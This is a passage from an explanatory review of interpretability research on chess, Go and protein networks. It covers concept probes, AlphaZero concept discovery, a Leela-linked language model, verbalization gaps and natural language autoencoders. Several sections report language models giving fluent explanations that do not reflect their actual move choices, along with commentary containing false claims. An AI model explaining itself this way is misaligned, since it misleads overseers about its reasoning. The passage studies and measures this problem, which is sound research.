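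The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%. It seems to have recognized groups with few empty neighbors without reliably counting those neighbors. Chen and colleagues tested only this small model, so the result does not show how current large models would do. But a judge with the same weakness would misjudge correct labels, like the earlier chess judge that noticed only half of all checks.

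### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled chess players, including three International Masters and nine FIDE Masters, compared the explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp. The players chose the one that better explained why one position was better, without knowing the methods or the scores. They read prose versions of the motifs. For BinProp, a program drafted the text from the facts that made the function return True, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote it.

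| Questions | Answers | Preferred BinProp (95% interval) | Preferred the higher score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the study does not establish that titled players prefer its explanations. The evidence that they prefer higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger, because two of the three intervals exclude 50% and the other barely includes it. Pairs of players who answered the same question agreed 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

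The increase from about 60% to 75% on unanimous questions could come partly from restricting the results to questions where players agreed, even if those questions are no different from the rest. Suppose two players answer every question, and each independently picks BinProp 60% of the time. They both pick it on 36% of the questions and both reject it on 16%, so they chose BinProp on 36/52, or 69%, of the unanimous questions.

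### Plausible, consistent and correct

When a language model explains its own move, it may also write a reasonable explanation that has little to do with its choice. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* calls for explanations that are accurate, substantiated and coherent, but an explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) distinguishes between plausible wording, consistency with the chosen move, and correctness.

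The study uses 200 endgame puzzles with known solutions. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, chose a move for each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, with calculations, or as a teacher would. A program then masked the moves named in the explanation. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the masked explanation and had to name the chosen move. If the explanation gives specific reasons for the move, the decoder should recover it.

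| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wording | Explanations of pawn endings that mention a typical idea for such endings | 78% |
| Consistency with the chosen move | Decoder names the move that GPT-4.1-mini chose | 38 to 40% |
| Correctness | GPT-4.1-mini's move is the puzzle's solution | 7 to 10% |

The decoder named the puzzle's solution in only 6 to 9% of cases. This is expected because GPT-4.1-mini rarely chose the solution, and a text supporting a wrong move should not lead the decoder to the right one.

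The consistency figure is probably too high, because GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder and might have chosen the same move from the position alone. With Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B as decoder, the rate fell to between 6% and 10%. Parfenova also tested these two decoders on 50 of the puzzles. Llama named GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the masked explanation and 68.0% with the unmasked one. For Qwen, the figures were 0.7%, 2.0% and 73.7%. The explanations therefore conveyed the move mostly by mentioning it explicitly, and their reasons added little that another model could use. However, the masking may have removed some legitimate reasons, and both decoders often failed to return a readable move.

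Chess vocabulary in an explanation was a poor sign that the move was correct. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was correct for 9% of the explanations that mentioned a typical idea and 14% of those that didn't. However, the decoder recovered the model's move more often from the first group (52%) than from the second (40%).

In another test, irrelevant explanations made Qwen2.5-32B less accurate when it ranked every legal move in the 50 puzzles. With a brief explanation from a different puzzle, the solution was among its top three moves 26% of the time, down from 42%. Calculation-style explanations from other puzzles lowered the figure from 40% to 22%, and the drop with teaching-style ones was smaller and less certain. This supports the earlier concern that an unrelated protein label could mislead the judge.

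People and programs can also find errors in a language model's explanations. Kim and colleagues had five strong players rate comments on 50 chess moves for correctness and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 for correctness and 0.84 for fluency. Guidance from an engine and from Leela's concepts raised these scores to 0.60 and 0.91. Comments by ordinary users of a chess site scored 0.62 on both measures, so they were about as correct as the guided comments but less fluent.

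Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split chess commentary into single claims and had a language model check them with programs that, for example, list the squares a piece attacks. By this measure, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong when it wrote without such tools and 9.2% when it could use them. They also collected 264 commentaries in which at least half the claims were wrong. An earlier scoring method, in which a language model rates the whole commentary using a chess engine's evaluation as a guide, gave 39.8% of these at least four out of five for relevance.

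Checking each claim catches false statements but not irrelevant ones. A true statement such as "Black has a pawn on d6" would pass even if it didn't help explain the move. Access to tools more than halved GPT-5.4's errors, but its commentary covered about 44% of experts' main ideas with or without them.

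## Features for which no ready word exists

A feature can have a consistent pattern and still resist labeling. This can happen for four reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Why words fail | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer lacks the term | An explainer that knows little chess sees a skewer and writes "attack on the king" | A better explainer |
| Only specialists have the term | The hexapeptide beta helix, the motif behind feature f/8386 | Specialist sources, or a specialist |
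| A correct description is very long | Rules with up to ten conditions for features of an Othello network | A longer label, or one written as code |
| No human concept matches | No confirmed case | Perhaps a new term, taught by examples |

The last two are hard to tell apart. A network is a finite program, so the calculations that produce a feature's activation are, in principle, a complete account of it. The important question is whether any account is short enough for a person to understand and use.

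### Looking for the words of Go players

One way to search a network for human concepts is to start from the words people use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) did this for Go. They collected 9,524 full-size games that volunteers had annotated for other players, with 458,182 comments. They took the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activity on a position, whether the comment on that position contained each term. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate human games and another, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning like AlphaGo Zero.

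The best-predicted term was "pincer", an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, with an AUROC of 0.91 in both networks. "Atari" reached only 0.69 and 0.73, and the average over the terms was about 0.7. The low scores are partly due to the comments, because annotators often leave out what is obvious to both players and mention things that never happened in the game. For patterns that a program could find on the board, such as ladders and walls, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98.

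High scores can also mislead. The ordinary word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, more than most Go terms, probably because annotators use it in particular kinds of position. The main limit, though, is that 30 probes can find at most 30 concepts, all of which players had already named. The searches based on annotated photographs and Swiss-Prot have the same limit.

### Concepts taught by example

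*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) started from the network instead. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers used four steps to look for directions in the network's activity that could explain a whole plan.

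1. **Find candidates.** They take positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. For each position, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search.
2. **Keep what is teachable.** They find positions that fit a candidate and train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. The candidate is useful if this student then chooses AlphaZero's move more often on the other positions. The student must start out agreeing with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of them, a condition that removed 97.6% of the candidates.
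3. **Keep what is new.** They try to rebuild each direction from the main directions of activity in grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's own games. A candidate passes if AlphaZero's games always give the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than one candidate in 50 survived both filters.
4. **Make puzzles.** Positions that fit a surviving concept become puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

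The search in the first step solves this problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here **v** is the concept's direction, and **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the network's activity *t* moves into the chosen line and into a worse one. At every move, the activity along **v** must be at least as high in the chosen line as in the worse one. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values in **v** keeps the number of neurons involved small. A direction of all zeros would meet these conditions as printed, so the actual procedure presumably also requires some minimum difference.

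Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never received labels for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
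| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But whole-number changes that fit these counts give a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than reported.

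The paper describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. They had run a similar control on the student networks, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions that illustrated a concept. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have allowed the same comparison. The score may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

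It is also unclear whether human language can express these concepts. The novelty filter compares a direction with positions from human games, not with human descriptions, and an idea that grandmasters seldom play may be easy to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough to justify a later queen sacrifice. Ordinary chess vocabulary is enough to describe all of this, and the grandmaster explained the idea well after seeing it. It is hard to state what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages and restrict the opponent's plans, but warn that this may not capture it fully. They suggest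 that a truly new concept may need a new term.

### Leela joined to a language model

A language model might explain a chess network better if it had access to the network's activity instead of a few example boards. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built such a system, QUEEN, in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. It joins BT5, a Leela network, to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. Extra layers feed the activity of each Leela layer into the language model while it writes.

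The researchers first trained only these connections, using questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces attack a square after a given sequence of moves. They then trained the language model on explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. In each of seven further rounds, the model explained a position and the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these explanations into a better one, and the first model trained on the result. The chess engine Stockfish checked the moves and discarded explanations that recommended worse moves.

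QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the chess site Lichess. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071. QUEEN needed Leela's activity, because a version given a written list of the pieces instead lost all its games. QUEEN's explanations improved less than its rating. GPT-5.6-Sol, which judged them on a scale from 1 to 5, gave them 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for their use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that invented tactical patterns may remain after the merging step and keep QUEEN's score for chess concepts low.

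The prose may not report what Leela computed, even when it is fluent and the moves are strong. Training rewarded good moves and imitation of other models' texts, and no step compared the prose with Leela's activity. The moves could depend on that activity while the stated reasons came from common patterns in chess writing. In one variant, the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with template sentences based on Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation rules. This variant had the higher rating at each of the first four stages. Both sources of prose worked with the same Leela network, so strong play does not depend on one particular account of Leela's reasons.

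Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This is evidence against copying, but where the moves differed, QUEEN's text cannot explain why Leela preferred its own move.

An intervention would better test whether an explanation is faithful. Lin and colleagues made an earlier Leela network much more likely to choose a checkmating move by removing its feature for one pawn. If researchers removed a similar feature inside QUEEN, a faithful explanation should stop citing the pawn as a reason against the move. If the move changed but the explanation still cited the pawn, the explanation would be based on something other than that feature.

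### Verbalization debt

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between QUEEN and Leela to the difficulty of expressing Leela's knowledge in language, and call it a form of verbalization debt. The term comes from Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, who use it for a more specific comparison. They trained two versions of a language model with 14 billion parameters to work with Leela. Both received a written summary of Leela's top moves, with probabilities and values. One also received Leela's activity, converted into 32 tokens that have no wording. These are four of the results:

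| Task | Summary only | Summary and activity |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move (accuracy) | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them (rank correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Comment on whole games (judge's score) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The debt is the difference between the columns, and a larger language model did not remove it. On interesting puzzles, a version with 4 billion parameters and access to the activity scored 0.38, while the larger version without access scored 0.08. The content of the extra tokens mattered. When they were filled with the output of a simpler board encoder, the score stayed at 0.08.

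Harini and colleagues conclude that verbalization is a structural bottleneck. Their results show that their summary left out useful information, but a much better description was possible. For example, they suggest that interest depends on how Leela spreads its probability over all the legal moves. A typical position has a few dozen legal moves, so the full list of probabilities would fit in a short paragraph. A fairer test would give the text-only version this list, along with labels and activations for Leela's features. If the text-only version still did worse, that would be better evidence that verbalization is the problem.

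The gap in playing strength between QUEEN and Leela is harder to interpret. A small language model may play worse than Leela because it reads the activity imperfectly or miscalculates, even if everything it needs could be put into words.

### Measurements in place of words

In proteins, a pattern can be measured instead of named. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* studies SAE features of the smallest ESM-2 model. For each residue, the method calculates 44 numbers from a stretch of 21 residues in the predicted structure. Most describe shape, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists and which parts from farther along the chain lie close in space. A few describe the mix of amino acids. A standard algorithm based on decision trees then learns to predict from these numbers where a feature is active.

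The measurements can distinguish features that share a label. Four features in one layer correctly have the same database label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but are active in different places. One is active near both ends of a helix-rich region, another in its middle, a third on the connection to the next such region, and the fourth in that next region.

In layer 4, the measurements predicted 92.8% of the features better than chance, but most of the predictions were weak. A feature is typically active on about 1% of residues, so even a weak relation can be statistically significant. The paper's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.01 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In that layer, 6% of the geometrically annotated features scored above 0.6, and 82% scored below 0.3.

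Measurement also has a closed vocabulary of 44 numbers that someone chose. They can reveal a shape that has no name, but not a chemical property that nobody measured. The trees that combine them are not easy to read either. The structures come from AlphaFold, another network, so the paper notes a risk of circularity.

A measurement can suggest an experiment even when a feature has no verbal label. The best predictor of feature f/373 is the distance along the chain between residues that lie close together in the folded protein. Reducing the feature's activation changed ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch, mainly for residues a few dozen positions apart, and larger reductions caused larger changes. This links the feature to the distance along the chain between touching residues.

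### The case that better descriptions will be enough

One view is that features without labels are mostly a temporary problem that better explainers and longer descriptions will solve. The best evidence for this view is how much of a network people can already describe. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although it was trained without human games. The study also found several understandable patterns without starting from a list of concepts. If a network that learned only from its own games developed concepts that players have names for, the game itself probably favors those concepts.

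Many features that seemed impossible to put into words were hard to describe at least partly because of the method used. Claude Fable 5 went from last to first of eight models at naming chess motifs once it could search for them. Radiologists recognized swollen loops of bowel in scans for which Gemini, which read only the reports, had found no label that passed. One-sentence labels lost some of the detail in Gu and colleagues' bird photographs, but a paragraph might recover part of it.

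When ordinary words are too vague, an explanation can use mathematics or code. People can also coin a term for a pattern and teach it through examples, as chess players once had to do for "skewer" and Go players for "atari".

The weakness of describing features with rules is length. Zhang's rules for the last layer of an Othello network were often accurate, but most were too complex for people to understand. A program can use a description with several pages of conditions, but a reader may not understand the feature any better.

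### The case for features that people cannot translate

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that networks may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They write about language models but say that the problem applies to trained networks in general. Their central point is that identifying a feature is different from interpreting it. Researchers can establish which inputs activate a feature, which other features it resembles and what changes when they suppress it, even if there is no short description of what it represents.

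Their strongest argument is that the shortage of strange features in the literature is weak evidence that they are rare, because researchers' methods will mostly find familiar concepts whatever else a network contains. Probes need a concept that someone has named, and when researchers find features without a list of concepts, they often judge those features by whether they can label them.

They also offer a counting argument. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, there are more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, which can be divided in 2ᴺ ways, so every division has a description, but it may be impossibly long.

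A set of 1,000 chess positions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, subsets. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, so almost no subset can have a 20-word label. But almost all of these subsets are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect training to produce features for them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether networks use distinctions that people cannot describe.

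In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim some evidence that a chess network develops unfamiliar concepts. They trained probes for six familiar concepts, such as control of the center, on a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy was up to 85% in early layers and typically 50 to 65% in a late one, and they describe the late layers as "alien". But this drop is not evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because a network that is about to choose a move may have no further use for a general concept, or may store it in a form that the probes cannot read. Tomlin and colleagues found the opposite trend in Go, where the terms players use were easiest to predict from later layers.

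Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a feature is a candidate for having no ready word if researchers can find it reliably, interventions show that it affects the network, and attempts to label it give weak or unstable results while the feature itself stays stable. Their examples are all hypothetical. One is a feature active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes a rule's meaning, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" seems a fair label for this feature, though the network's distinction could be more precise.

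A polysemantic feature could also meet all three criteria. If a feature responds to cat faces and car fronts, one explainer may describe the cats and another the cars, so the labels will be unstable even though the feature is stable and has real effects. Researchers would have to rule this out, perhaps by checking whether the examples split into groups that separate features could represent.

Of the cases so far, the abdominal scan feature I87 may come closest to being a feature for which no ready word exists. Researchers know which organs it depends on, but it still has no specific label. However, nobody has shown that medicine lacks a concept for it. It could be a mixture of known findings, or a single finding that radiologists seldom write down.

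### Text that identifies without explaining

A recent method seems to measure directly how much of a network's activity fits into words. A natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, consists of two adapted copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activity at one point in the original model into a short English text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activity. Training improves both by reducing the difference between the original activity **h** and the reconstruction **ĥ**. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

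$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

𝔼 stands for an average over many inputs, and **h̄** is the average activity. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average. For three Claude models, the score was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) shows how a text can score well even if part of it is false, so the 60 to 80% figure does not mean that people can now understand that share of this activity. Its example is a text stating that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activity. The part about the decision could then be true,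 false or missing without affecting the score. If it does affect the score, that is because its wording moved the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

An experiment by the method's developers fits this account. They removed individual claims about the input from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Removing true claims did the most harm on average, but removing false claims related to the input did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. A false claim can therefore help the reconstruction if it is related to the input. The share of invented details also did not fall during training.

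In the counting example, there are enough 76-word sequences to give every subset of 1,000 positions its own text. A reconstructor could learn to decode these texts perfectly, even though most would be codes rather than descriptions. The developers limit this risk by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and then penalizing it for departing from their style, and they found little evidence of hidden codes.

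This argument weakens a hopeful reading of the score, but it doesn't support the view that some features cannot be translated, because the missing 20 to 40% may be due to short texts or an imperfect verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does, and testing those claims by intervention. Researchers would edit one claim in the text, reconstruct the activity from the original and edited texts, and steer the model along the difference. In the developers' test, changing a planned rhyme in the text from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steering this way made the model end the line with "mouse" about half the time.

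### Evidence that would tell the positions apart

Experiments can't prove that a feature has no translation, because someone may find one later, but they can give evidence for or against it. The simplest experiment is to vary the length of the label and the ability of the explainer. For features that pass an intruder test, researchers could compare labels of 10, 100 and 1,000 words on new examples that include hard negatives. If scores keep rising toward the accuracy of a judge who sees examples instead of a label, the earlier labels were too short or the explainer wasn't skilled enough. If scores level off well below that accuracy, even when specialists write the labels, it is more likely that the feature has no translation.

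An extended version of the grandmaster study would test the same question on people. One group would study positions that illustrate a concept, a second would read the best available description of it, and a third would study random AlphaZero positions. If the first two groups improved equally and did better than the third, the description would be a usable translation of the concept. If only the examples helped, however the concept was described, people could learn the concept but not yet state it. If no group improved, the result would be ambiguous, because the concept might be too hard to learn in the time available. Cui and colleagues also report the score of an engine that always plays its best move, so researchers could express the benefit of a description as a share of the distance to that score.

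A description should also predict what happens when researchers change the feature. Suppose one team receives only a verbal label, and another receives the feature's activating inputs, its neighbors and the results of some earlier interventions. Both teams predict the effects of new interventions. If the second team is consistently better, even when the first has long labels written by specialists, the network's structure contains information that the labels leave out. The result would be more convincing if the same feature appeared in separately trained networks and did not split into simpler parts.
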